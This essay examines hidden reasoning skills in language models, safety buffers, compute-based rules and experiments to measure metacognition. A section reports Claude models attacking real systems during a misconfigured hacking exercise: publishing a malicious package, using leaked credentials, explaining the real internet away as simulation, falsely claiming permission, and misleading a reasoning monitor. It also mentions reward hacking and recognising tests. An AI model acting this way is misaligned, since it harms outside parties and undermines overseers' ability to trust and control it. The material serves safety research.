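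Better reasoning could also speed up AI research, which would raise the growth rate of effective compute. This is plausible, since a model that mistakes a fault in its own experiment for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch AI's tests, wastes the time of the people working with it. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, so that a level needing 1,000 times today's amount is three years away. Suppose also that the released skills are worth a tenfold increase in compute and make research progress 20% faster. The one-off gain cuts the wait to two years, and the faster research cuts it to one year and eight months. In this example, the faster research saves more time than the one-off gain only for levels that need over ten million times today's effective compute. The one-off gain therefore matters more for most near-term forecasts, unless the effect on research is much larger than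 20% or keeps growing.

### Rules that count training compute

Many more organisations can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and some methods needed less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. Prompts and scaffolds need no further training.

This causes trouble for rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. A rule might cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it wouldn't apply to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. If someone found a way a year later to release unused skills equivalent to ten times the training compute, the model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit, even though the extra training added at most 1% to the actual total. Lowering the limit tenfold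 would cover this model, but also many others that nobody will ever improve that much. Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules for training runs need to be combined with rules for enhancements and deployment.

If users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor what goes in and out, limit how often people use it, or withdraw a feature. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define the network), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall existing copies. An improvement discovered years later would work on those copies too. A method that needs a lot of inference may be too expensive for a large business but affordable for someone who wants to complete one harmful task.

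Davidson and colleagues also distinguished enhancements that help with one dangerous task from those that help with almost everything. Metacognition is probably mostly the second kind. They cite a language-model agent that researched a person online and drafted a phishing email tailored to them, but made several critical mistakes. An agent that caught such mistakes would be more useful for honest work and more dangerous if a criminal used it.

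A pause on large training runs would also leave models' unused reasoning skills available. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and using these skills is equivalent to a tenfold increase, models could still gain a year's worth of normal progress during the pause. That could offset the full effect of a one-year pause on ability, but only a tenth of the effect of a ten-year pause. Some of the gain might help, since safety researchers could use the improved models during the pause. Anyone proposing a short pause should still consider how much these skills could add, and whether the pause would also cover fine-tuning and scaffolds.

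### The safety buffer

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If a model has skills it doesn't show by default, a plain test will make it look safer than it is. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best available enhancements and treating even those results as a lower bound, because better enhancements may appear later. They also suggested a *safety buffer*, meaning that protective measures start before a model's abilities reach a dangerous level.

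The stock-and-flow arithmetic gives a rough size for the buffer. If people might later improve a model by the equivalent of ten times its training compute, protection has to start at a level of ability that takes a tenth as much compute as the dangerous one. With tenfold growth a year, that means restricting models about a year earlier than the tests alone would suggest, which burdens developers and users. The buffer can be smaller if the developer monitors use and can respond to new enhancements. For a model with published weights, the buffer has to cover every improvement that anyone finds while people still use the model.

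For its buffer in 2023, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense if a user can try repeatedly and recognise a success. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A low pass mark can still miss unused skill in long tasks. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that succeeds about once in ten million attempts would appear to have no ability, but training could raise its success rate to 11%, just above Anthropic's pass mark. Testing each step separately would show how close the model already was.

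### How developers' frameworks treat hidden ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a leading model's abilities as a lower bound. This principle is sound, but setting a buffer also requires some estimate of how far the model's real ability might exceed the test result.

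OpenAI also acts before a model reaches a threshold, which has some of the effect of a buffer. When its models approached the "high" level for biology in June 2025, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In a later post on cyber capabilities, OpenAI applied the same approach to its Astra models.

Anthropic's original policy linked levels of ability to required protections, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. That commitment depended on accurate tests, since the company wouldn't know to pause if its tests missed that a model had reached that level. Anthropic (2026) substantially rewrote the policy in February. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports and on outside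 review of them. Unlike a single test before release, regular reports could take account of new ways to draw out a model's abilities, provided that they also cover models already in use.

### Herd's case for alignment

So far, unused skill looks bad for safety. But the skills include noticing one's own mistakes, and Herd argued in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* that improving them might be good on balance.

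Developers plan to use AI systems to help with alignment research. If models get better at complex reasoning but no better at finding their own errors, people will accept work that reads well but contains a subtle mistake, because it is too hard for them to check. Herd considers this at least as likely a route to disaster as an AI that schemes against its developers.

Herd imagines an agent that reads several hundred papers and posts about alignment and maps their claims. A sceptic could ask it where optimists have answered the worry that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to very different situations. The agent could answer without superhuman intelligence, but it would have to read a great deal, track which arguments actually respond to which, notice what authors assume without arguing for it, and avoid favouring a conclusion because it is pleasing. Herd expected a language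 model of early 2026 to produce an elegant answer with errors that only someone who had already done the reading would notice.

One commenter doubted that people would believe such a system. If its answer were that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that developers should slow down, critics would say its makers had trained it to give that answer. Better reasoning wouldn't earn trust on its own, but showing which passages support each claim could help, because people on both sides could then check a sample.

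Herd also argues that reflection might change how a model behaves. People who feel an urge to punch someone usually stop to inspect it before acting. A model with similar habits might notice that tampering with the tests for its code goes against most of its training and instructions, or catch itself writing an unwanted new goal into its long-term memory. Herd describes these as actions the system wouldn't "endorse on reflection", but admits that it is unclear what endorsement means for a model whose views change so easily with context.

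Reasoning models offer some support. A commenter pointed out that they became better at judging which requests to refuse, and that a system has to work out the right thing to do before it can do it. The commenter also listed a side effect of reasoning training called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task.

Herd cautioned that metacognition doesn't create good values, and that a badly aligned system that catches its own mistakes would pursue the wrong aims more competently. Better self-correction might also hide problems and lead developers to put less work into alignment. Herd expects methods of this kind to work up to roughly human level and probably to fail soon after. Better self-monitoring may also help a model recognise tests, which would make its test results a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

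Sycophancy is another obstacle because it has a separate cause. As long as training rewards answers that please people, helping a model detect its errors may do little to reduce sycophancy.

### The dispute over slop

A year earlier, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski made a similar case in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Demski started from a scenario by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in which a company asks an early but powerful AI how to keep a superintelligence safe, gets a plausible answer that doesn't work, and builds the superintelligence. Nobody can test the answer in advance without running the risk it is supposed to prevent.

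Demski found models worse than useless for original mathematics because their proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove. That complaint is out of date, now that models write new proofs that software can check. But Demski also worried more broadly that models become convincing faster than they become correct, and this could still apply to safety arguments, which have no proof checker. Demski wanted models to connect their knowledge across contexts, recognise its limits, and prefer reasons to rationalisations. Demski argued that work on this serves safety even though it also makes AI more capable.

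One critic in the comments replied that "AI that produces slop" is nearly a synonym for AI that doesn't work very well, so reducing slop is ordinary capabilities research. The critic also asked why an AI whose safety ideas are slop would have good ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change raises performance and discard the useless ideas, and that the dangerous ideas are the ones that appear to work at first and cause trouble much later.

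Another commenter suggested that the right project might bring helpful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought dangerous ones forward. The critic thought the ratio was closer to one to one, because correct understanding of complicated subjects is what dangerous AI still lacks. The critic added that safety researchers could get less sloppy assistants by doing nothing for six months, which obviously wouldn't help.

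To illustrate the disagreement, suppose reliable reasoning would arrive in year 5 and dangerous AI in year 6, so safety researchers would have a reliable assistant for one year before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose also that publishing a new method brings reliable reasoning forward to year 3.

| What dangerous AI is waiting for | Dangerous AI arrives | Time with a reliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
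| Reliable reasoning, then one more year of work | Year 4 | 1 year |
| Something else that arrives in year 6, such as enough compute | Year 6 | 3 years |

The first row is the critic's view. If it is right, publishing gives everyone two years less to prepare and has no benefit. The critic considered whether compute might be the other bottleneck, but thought the world already had far more than enough compute for superintelligence.

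Demski thought the number of months isn't all that matters. A sloppy AI does very well on the tasks people can easily test, then fails suddenly on slightly different ones, where people assume it will still be competent. Another critic objected that time is precious, and that people who want to race ahead already have plenty of excuses without an AI's bad safety plan. In reply, Demski compared the choice to giving magic sneakers to a reckless teenager who is liable to run off a cliff. The shoes make the teenager run faster, but also improve their eyesight, reactions and judgement. Someone who cares most about whether the teenager reaches adulthood might well give them the shoes.

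Demski's argument depends on developers listening when an AI says "I don't know", a condition Demski accepted in the thread. If they would continue regardless, that AI is no safer than one that invents a solution, and giving developers better tools mostly speeds up their work.

Neither side discussed how an overhang affects this dispute. If current models already have the skills, someone will probably unlock them eventually. Doing so while models are too weak to be very dangerous gives researchers time to study the result. If the skills stay hidden until models are much stronger, unlocking them could abruptly take those models past a dangerous level. This is a reason to find the skills early, though it supports careful testing more clearly than publishing every method. The argument also fails if the critic is right that these skills are the last thing AI needs to become dangerous.

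### Models that explained away the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases that help test Herd's claim. In each, a Claude model had to break into a practice target and find a secret as part of a hacking exercise. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and it attacked real systems.

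In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was a simulation.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. This looks like an unused skill, because the model could tell real systems from simulated ones but mostly didn't while working on the task. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since only the copies were answering a direct question. A fairer comparison comes from an internal research model that stopped to investigate whether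 its surroundings were real. It read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

Better monitoring might not have been enough, however. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes to see what would alter the models' behaviour.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real, just before it commits to the upload | Says the target may be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but acts outside its sandbox about 45% of the time either way |
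| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems are in scope | Stops in 90% of replays if the reminder comes last, and in 40% if three turns follow it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system forbidding access | Acts against the target in about 23% of replays instead of 69% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target is real | Backs off within ten turns in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |

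In the first row, monitoring improved but control didn't, as the model expressed doubt and then continued. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A model shouldn't wait until it is certain that a company is real before it stops. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should stop when the chance that the company is real is above roughly 1%. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

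This was part of a pattern. When Mythos 5 said harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it fell back on saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Prompting the model to reflect mostly produced a better excuse, which is a serious problem for Herd's hope that reflection will catch bad actions.

Opus 4.7 responded much better to questions. It had recognised that it was attacking a real company, but in 75% of answers it said that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had none. In replays of the original run, it raised the issue unprompted only 1.5% of the time. A habit of asking "who authorised this?" might have prevented the attack. This is good evidence for Herd, at least for a model that acts on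 the answer.

The internal research model fell in between. In 75% of its answers, it stated that it wouldn't proceed against a real target, but it usually continued by arguing that this one was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. When Anthropic told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task within four turns of losing its original target in every replay. Giving a model permission to stop may help it act on its doubts, and doing so requires no new training.

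These results are limited because most replays started from transcripts that already contained bad behaviour, which encourages more of it, and because other models did much of the grading. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 reasoned badly about the harm or gave it too little weight. Anthropic found weak signs inside the network that the model had doubts it didn't express, but considered these signs inconclusive. If the model gave the harm too little weight, better metacognition would mainly help it finish the exercise.

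Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the talk of simulation led it to treat them as acceptable. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. In Wentworth's scenario, a convincing but false argument also misleads whoever is supposed to check it. A checker should therefore sometimes review a model's actions without reading its explanation.

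Targeted training seems to help. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained a copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 on a wider set of such alignment tasks and compared it with the finished model. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished model about 4.1. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, these newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. They did so only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake, so their rate is hard to interpret.

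Anthropic had early versions of some of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it built one model with them and one without. It released the one without, which it had also trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found that model much more usable, and the difference in alignment scores looked small at the time. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Herd expects commercial pressure to improve metacognition because customers want correct answers. But customers also want an assistant that works without interrupting them, and a model that stops to question its task can look like a worse product.

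## Experiments that would show whether easy gains remain

Comparing Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on the early alignment tasks and one not, could show whether the tasks helped that model, but not whether a larger model would have needed them. Testing that would require repeating the comparison at several levels of training compute, with a definition of "easy gain" that a result could contradict.

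### What counts as low-hanging fruit

The claim that metacognition offers low-hanging fruit has five parts. Researchers could test it by setting a cut-off for each part before they start, for example:

| The gain must be | Possible cut-off |
|---|---|
| Large | Worth at least three times the training compute, with no extra inference |
| Cheap | Under 1% of the model's training compute and under a year of one researcher's time |
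| Available on strong current models | Shown on a model no more than six months behind the best |
| Lasting | At least half remains when developers apply the method to the next generation |
| General | At least half appears on kinds of problem that the training left out |

These numbers are arbitrary, but without some numbers almost any result could be made to fit the claim. Double-Checker would miss the first cut-off because it used roughly 2.2 times the compute, and its models were well behind the best. OpenAI's o1 would probably pass on size, but OpenAI wasn't aiming at metacognition.

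The cost of a gain should include failed attempts. If a team tries 20 methods at $500,000 each and one works, the gain cost $10 million. The best of 20 noisy results will also look better than it is, so the team should test that method again on new problems.

### The crossed experiment

Suppose a developer trains four models with the same recipe, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of pretraining compute, and makes two copies of each. One copy of each model gets the same metacognitive training, and the other gets an equal amount of ordinary training. All eight then take the same test. The scores in this table are invented, and the last three columns show three possible outcomes for the copies with metacognitive training.

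| Pretraining compute | Without | With: scaling absorbs the gain | With: gains add | With: gains multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% | 38% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 48% | 48% | 44% |
| 100 | 50% | 54% | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 68% | 74% |

In this example, training a model with ten times the compute adds 10 points. If scaling absorbs the method's gain, that gain shrinks from 12 points to 1 as models grow, so using the method goes from matching a 16-fold increase in training compute to matching a 1.3-fold increase. If the gains from scaling and the method add, the method's gain stays at 8 points, which matches about a 6.3-fold increase at every size. If they multiply, the method's gain grows from 2 points to 14, and the matching increase in compute rises from 1.6-fold to 25-fold.

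Researchers who studied only the 100-unit model would find 8 points in both of the last two columns, so they couldn't tell adding from multiplying. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same difference for algorithms in general. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, a gain that doesn't depend on scale shifts the line up, while one that does can change its slope. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

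All eight copies should also go through the same ordinary post-training before the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that base models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than those trained with less, but the best performance reached after post-training rises much more steadily with compute.

The experiment needs a lot of questions. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, one score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing the gain in the smallest model with the gain in the largest involves four scores, which doubles the error to 3.2 points and gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. An experiment of that size can detect the large changes in the table but could easily miss a change of 4 points. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to 2 points either way. The experiment also needs repeated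 training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can produce different scores.

Small models also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues pretrained models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of settings came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Trying four random settings would find a good one 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. If the small baseline model is badly tuned, metacognitive training can appear to help small models most even if it only makes up for poor settings.

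### Controls

Suppose a paper reports that a page of guidance on checking one's work raises a model's score from 50% to 60%. Adding controls one at a time might give these results, which are again invented:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline from an earlier paper | 50% |
| Same baseline, rerun in the new software | 52% |
| Rerun baseline, allowed as many tokens as the guided model | 55% |
| Same tokens, plus a page of generic advice | 57% |
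| Same tokens, plus the metacognitive guidance | 60% |

Only 3 of the 10 points come from the content of the guidance. The rerun is needed because software and marking rules differ between papers. Token counts are kept equal because longer reasoning can raise scores even if the model monitors itself no better. Generic advice, such as a page of encouragement to work carefully, shows how much any long prompt would change scores. If the method is training rather than a prompt, the control is the same amount of ordinary training.

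The test also needs unseen problem types, because guidance that researchers write after studying a model's successful traces might work only on the kinds of problem those traces came from. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. This may be because training changes which strategies a model tends to use. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24, so a strategy that helps with maths may replace one that another subject needs.

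The experiment is also worth repeating in a second model family, because the relationship between size and self-monitoring seems to vary between families. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) measured self-monitoring through models' decisions to withdraw answers. The score fell with size in the Qwen family (from 30 to 11), rose in GPT-5.4 (from 17 to 28) and barely changed in Gemma. The largest Qwen model was a specialised coding model, so differences in training may explain part of its low score. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that changing it had opposite effects on monitoring in Mistral and Gemma 2 models.

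Finally, the person or model that writes the guidance or labels the training data shouldn't also grade the results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to judge which of two reasoning traces was more trustworthy, using labels from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B later preferred the trained model's own traces to those of a conventionally trained model 56% of the time, after a correction for position bias. The researchers checked its judgments against people's, but the trained model might still have learned to write traces that Qwen3-235B favors, along with learning to reason better. Testing on problems with a definite right answer mostly avoids this risk.

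### Telling better monitoring from better task skill

A model that gets more answers right and catches more of its errors may have improved only at the task. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated answering from judging by having one model write answers and another judge them. For each problem, the first model wrote 128 answers and the second scored them. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the approved answers with the accuracy of all 128. If 60% of all the answers are right and 70% of the approved ones are, the gap is 10 points. Dividing by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of 25%.

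The gap grew with stronger judges and shrank with stronger writers when the other role was held fixed. It probably shrank because stronger writers' mistakes are harder to spot. When a model judges its own work, scaling it up strengthens both the writer and the judge, so its results mix the two effects.

The crossed experiment could use the same idea. The copy without metacognitive training writes a set of answers, and both copies then judge that set. Suppose discrimination is 65% for the untrained copy and 75% for the trained one. The trained copy might still owe its advantage to solving more of the problems itself, so the researchers need a third copy, trained only to give right answers until its accuracy matches. If the third copy also reaches 75%, better task skill explains the gain. If it stays near 65%, monitoring has improved. (On true-or-false questions, the M-ratio offers another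 check.)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* includes a test close to this. The researchers put each trivia question to a model twice, in separate conversations. One asked for the answer and the other asked whether the model knew it. They scored self-knowledge as

*z*(share of "yes" when the answer is right) − *z*(share of "yes" when it is wrong)

where *z* again converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A model that says "yes" for 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones scores 0.84. Zero is chance, and the researchers regard 1 as moderate. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using three different rewards.

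| Reward | Accuracy | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.9% | 0.20 |
| Right answers only | 44.2% | 0.24 |
| Accurate self-reports only | 35.7% | 0.65 |
| Both | 41.9% | 0.93 |

Rewarding right answers hardly improved self-knowledge, which counts against the idea that ordinary training produces it as a side effect. But that reward raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, and a much larger gain might have improved self-knowledge more. In a first attempt at rewarding self-reports alone, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know", so its self-reports were accurate but its answers were useless.

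The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the same model, a method for improving calibration cut the calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised self-knowledge only to 0.43. A method that teaches models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge did very well on its own measure, but self-knowledge fell from 0.44 to −0.24 in the version of the model the researchers used for that test.

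None of these measures shows whether a model acts on its doubts. To test that, researchers could give each copy the same number of retries, let it choose which answers to redo, and compare the results with those from retries chosen at random.

### The closest existing experiments

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also comes closest to the crossed experiment, because the researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 the same way.

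| Parameters | Self-knowledge before | Self-knowledge after | Gain | Gain in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 7.9 points |
| 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 15.4 points |
| 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 7.1 points |
| 14 billion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.9 points |

The training's gain in self-knowledge score nearly disappears as models get larger. But discrimination, which uses the model's full range of confidence instead of a yes or no, still improved by almost 6 points in the largest model. And when the researchers tested the three smaller models on school science questions, which the training hadn't included, self-knowledge rose by 0.14 in two of them and by 0.34 in the largest of the three. How the gain changes with model size therefore depends on the measure and the subject.

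An older model of the same size, Qwen1.5 14B, started at 0.21 and reached 0.88. Something other than parameter count, perhaps more or better training data, had already given the newer 14B model most of the skill. Much stronger commercial models scored no higher than the trained small ones (0.94 for GPT 5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash). Leading models may therefore have room to improve, but only their developers can give them this training to find out.

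Li and colleagues applied their method, then ordinary reinforcement learning, to Qwen3 models of three sizes. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it declined unanswerable questions, with a penalty for needless refusals.

| Parameters | Gain over standard training | Gain over an equal number of ordinary maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 5.9 | −2.5 |
| 8 billion | 5.1 | 0.5 |
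| 14 billion | 5.6 | 2.0 |

The gains look additive when the method is compared with standard training, but compared with the fairer control, it hurts the smallest model and helps the largest. This is what we would expect if the method's value grew with scale, though the differences are small and three sizes can't establish a trend. The table does show that leaving out a control can change the conclusion about scale as well as the measured gain.

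*Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in a 3-billion-parameter model (19.7 points) and a 14-billion-parameter one (20.1 points). But its method also teaches the models new facts, so the gains could be similar at both sizes even if the metacognitive part contributed little.

Song and colleagues covered more model families but gave none of them metacognitive training, so their study shows only how models perform without it. With some ways of judging answers, the relative gap on maths problems grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute. People who expect scaling to supply monitoring can cite this result, but sceptics can reply that the absolute gap did not grow in the same way.

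The task also mattered a lot. On factual questions, judging added less than a point at any size of Qwen-2. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and the answers it approved were right 17 points more often. The near-zero result for facts is compatible with the trivia study, because Song and colleagues asked models to choose among answers to the same question, while models in the trivia study judged which questions they could answer.

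### Scaling studies of reinforcement learning

A metacognitive reward can help in two ways. It can make a model learn faster, or it can raise the level at which learning stops. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these effects with an S-shaped curve:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score before training, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, *C*mid is 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) and *B* is 1. One new reward halves *C*mid, and another raises the ceiling to 65%.

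| GPU-hours | Ordinary reward | Faster learning | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 58.6% | 61.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 64.7% |

A short experiment would favour the faster reward, even though its advantage almost vanishes in a long one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. They also found that many popular adjustments mainly change how fast models learn. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run predicted the next 50,000 well, so researchers may not need to finish every run. But Khatri and colleagues measured how often models solved maths and coding problems, and didn't test monitoring.

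*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained every configuration three times. Larger models learned more from the same compute, though the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. The training brought little benefit outside maths, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. The study had no metacognitive training, but training a second copy of each model with a metacognitive reward would bring it very close to the crossed experiment.

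The same addition would work for the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, which already vary pretraining as well, though only in small models.

### What developers could publish

Outsiders can run the crossed experiment on open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They can't run it on the leading models, because they would need several models built with one recipe at different levels of compute, including small ones that developers may never release. Successive public versions are a poor substitute because the recipe changes between them. Outsiders would also need to train the models and know what their training already included. A leading model may have had metacognitive training before release, and outsiders would then have no copy without that training to compare it with.

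Some measurements require no training but still aren't possible yet. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* postpones a fuller analysis because that would require token probabilities from closed models. Other experiments do require training, and Shen and colleagues call systematic sweeps over both training stages "prohibitively expensive at frontier scale".

Developers can do much of this more easily, since they already train small models to test ideas. They could publish useful figures without revealing their methods:

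- the ratio of training compute between the models they compared, such as 1 to 10 to 100, without the absolute amounts
- accuracy and tokens used at each size, with and without the metacognitive training
- discrimination on a fixed set of answers, including the result for a copy trained only to give right answers
- the same figures for subjects that the training left out
- the change in the newest model's scores when they drop a metacognitive method that helped the previous one

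The last figure would be the most informative about whether gains persist, and it needs only one extra training run. A developer could still publish only the comparisons that make its methods look good. Naming the measures before the runs finish and letting an outside evaluator choose the test questions would each make that harder.
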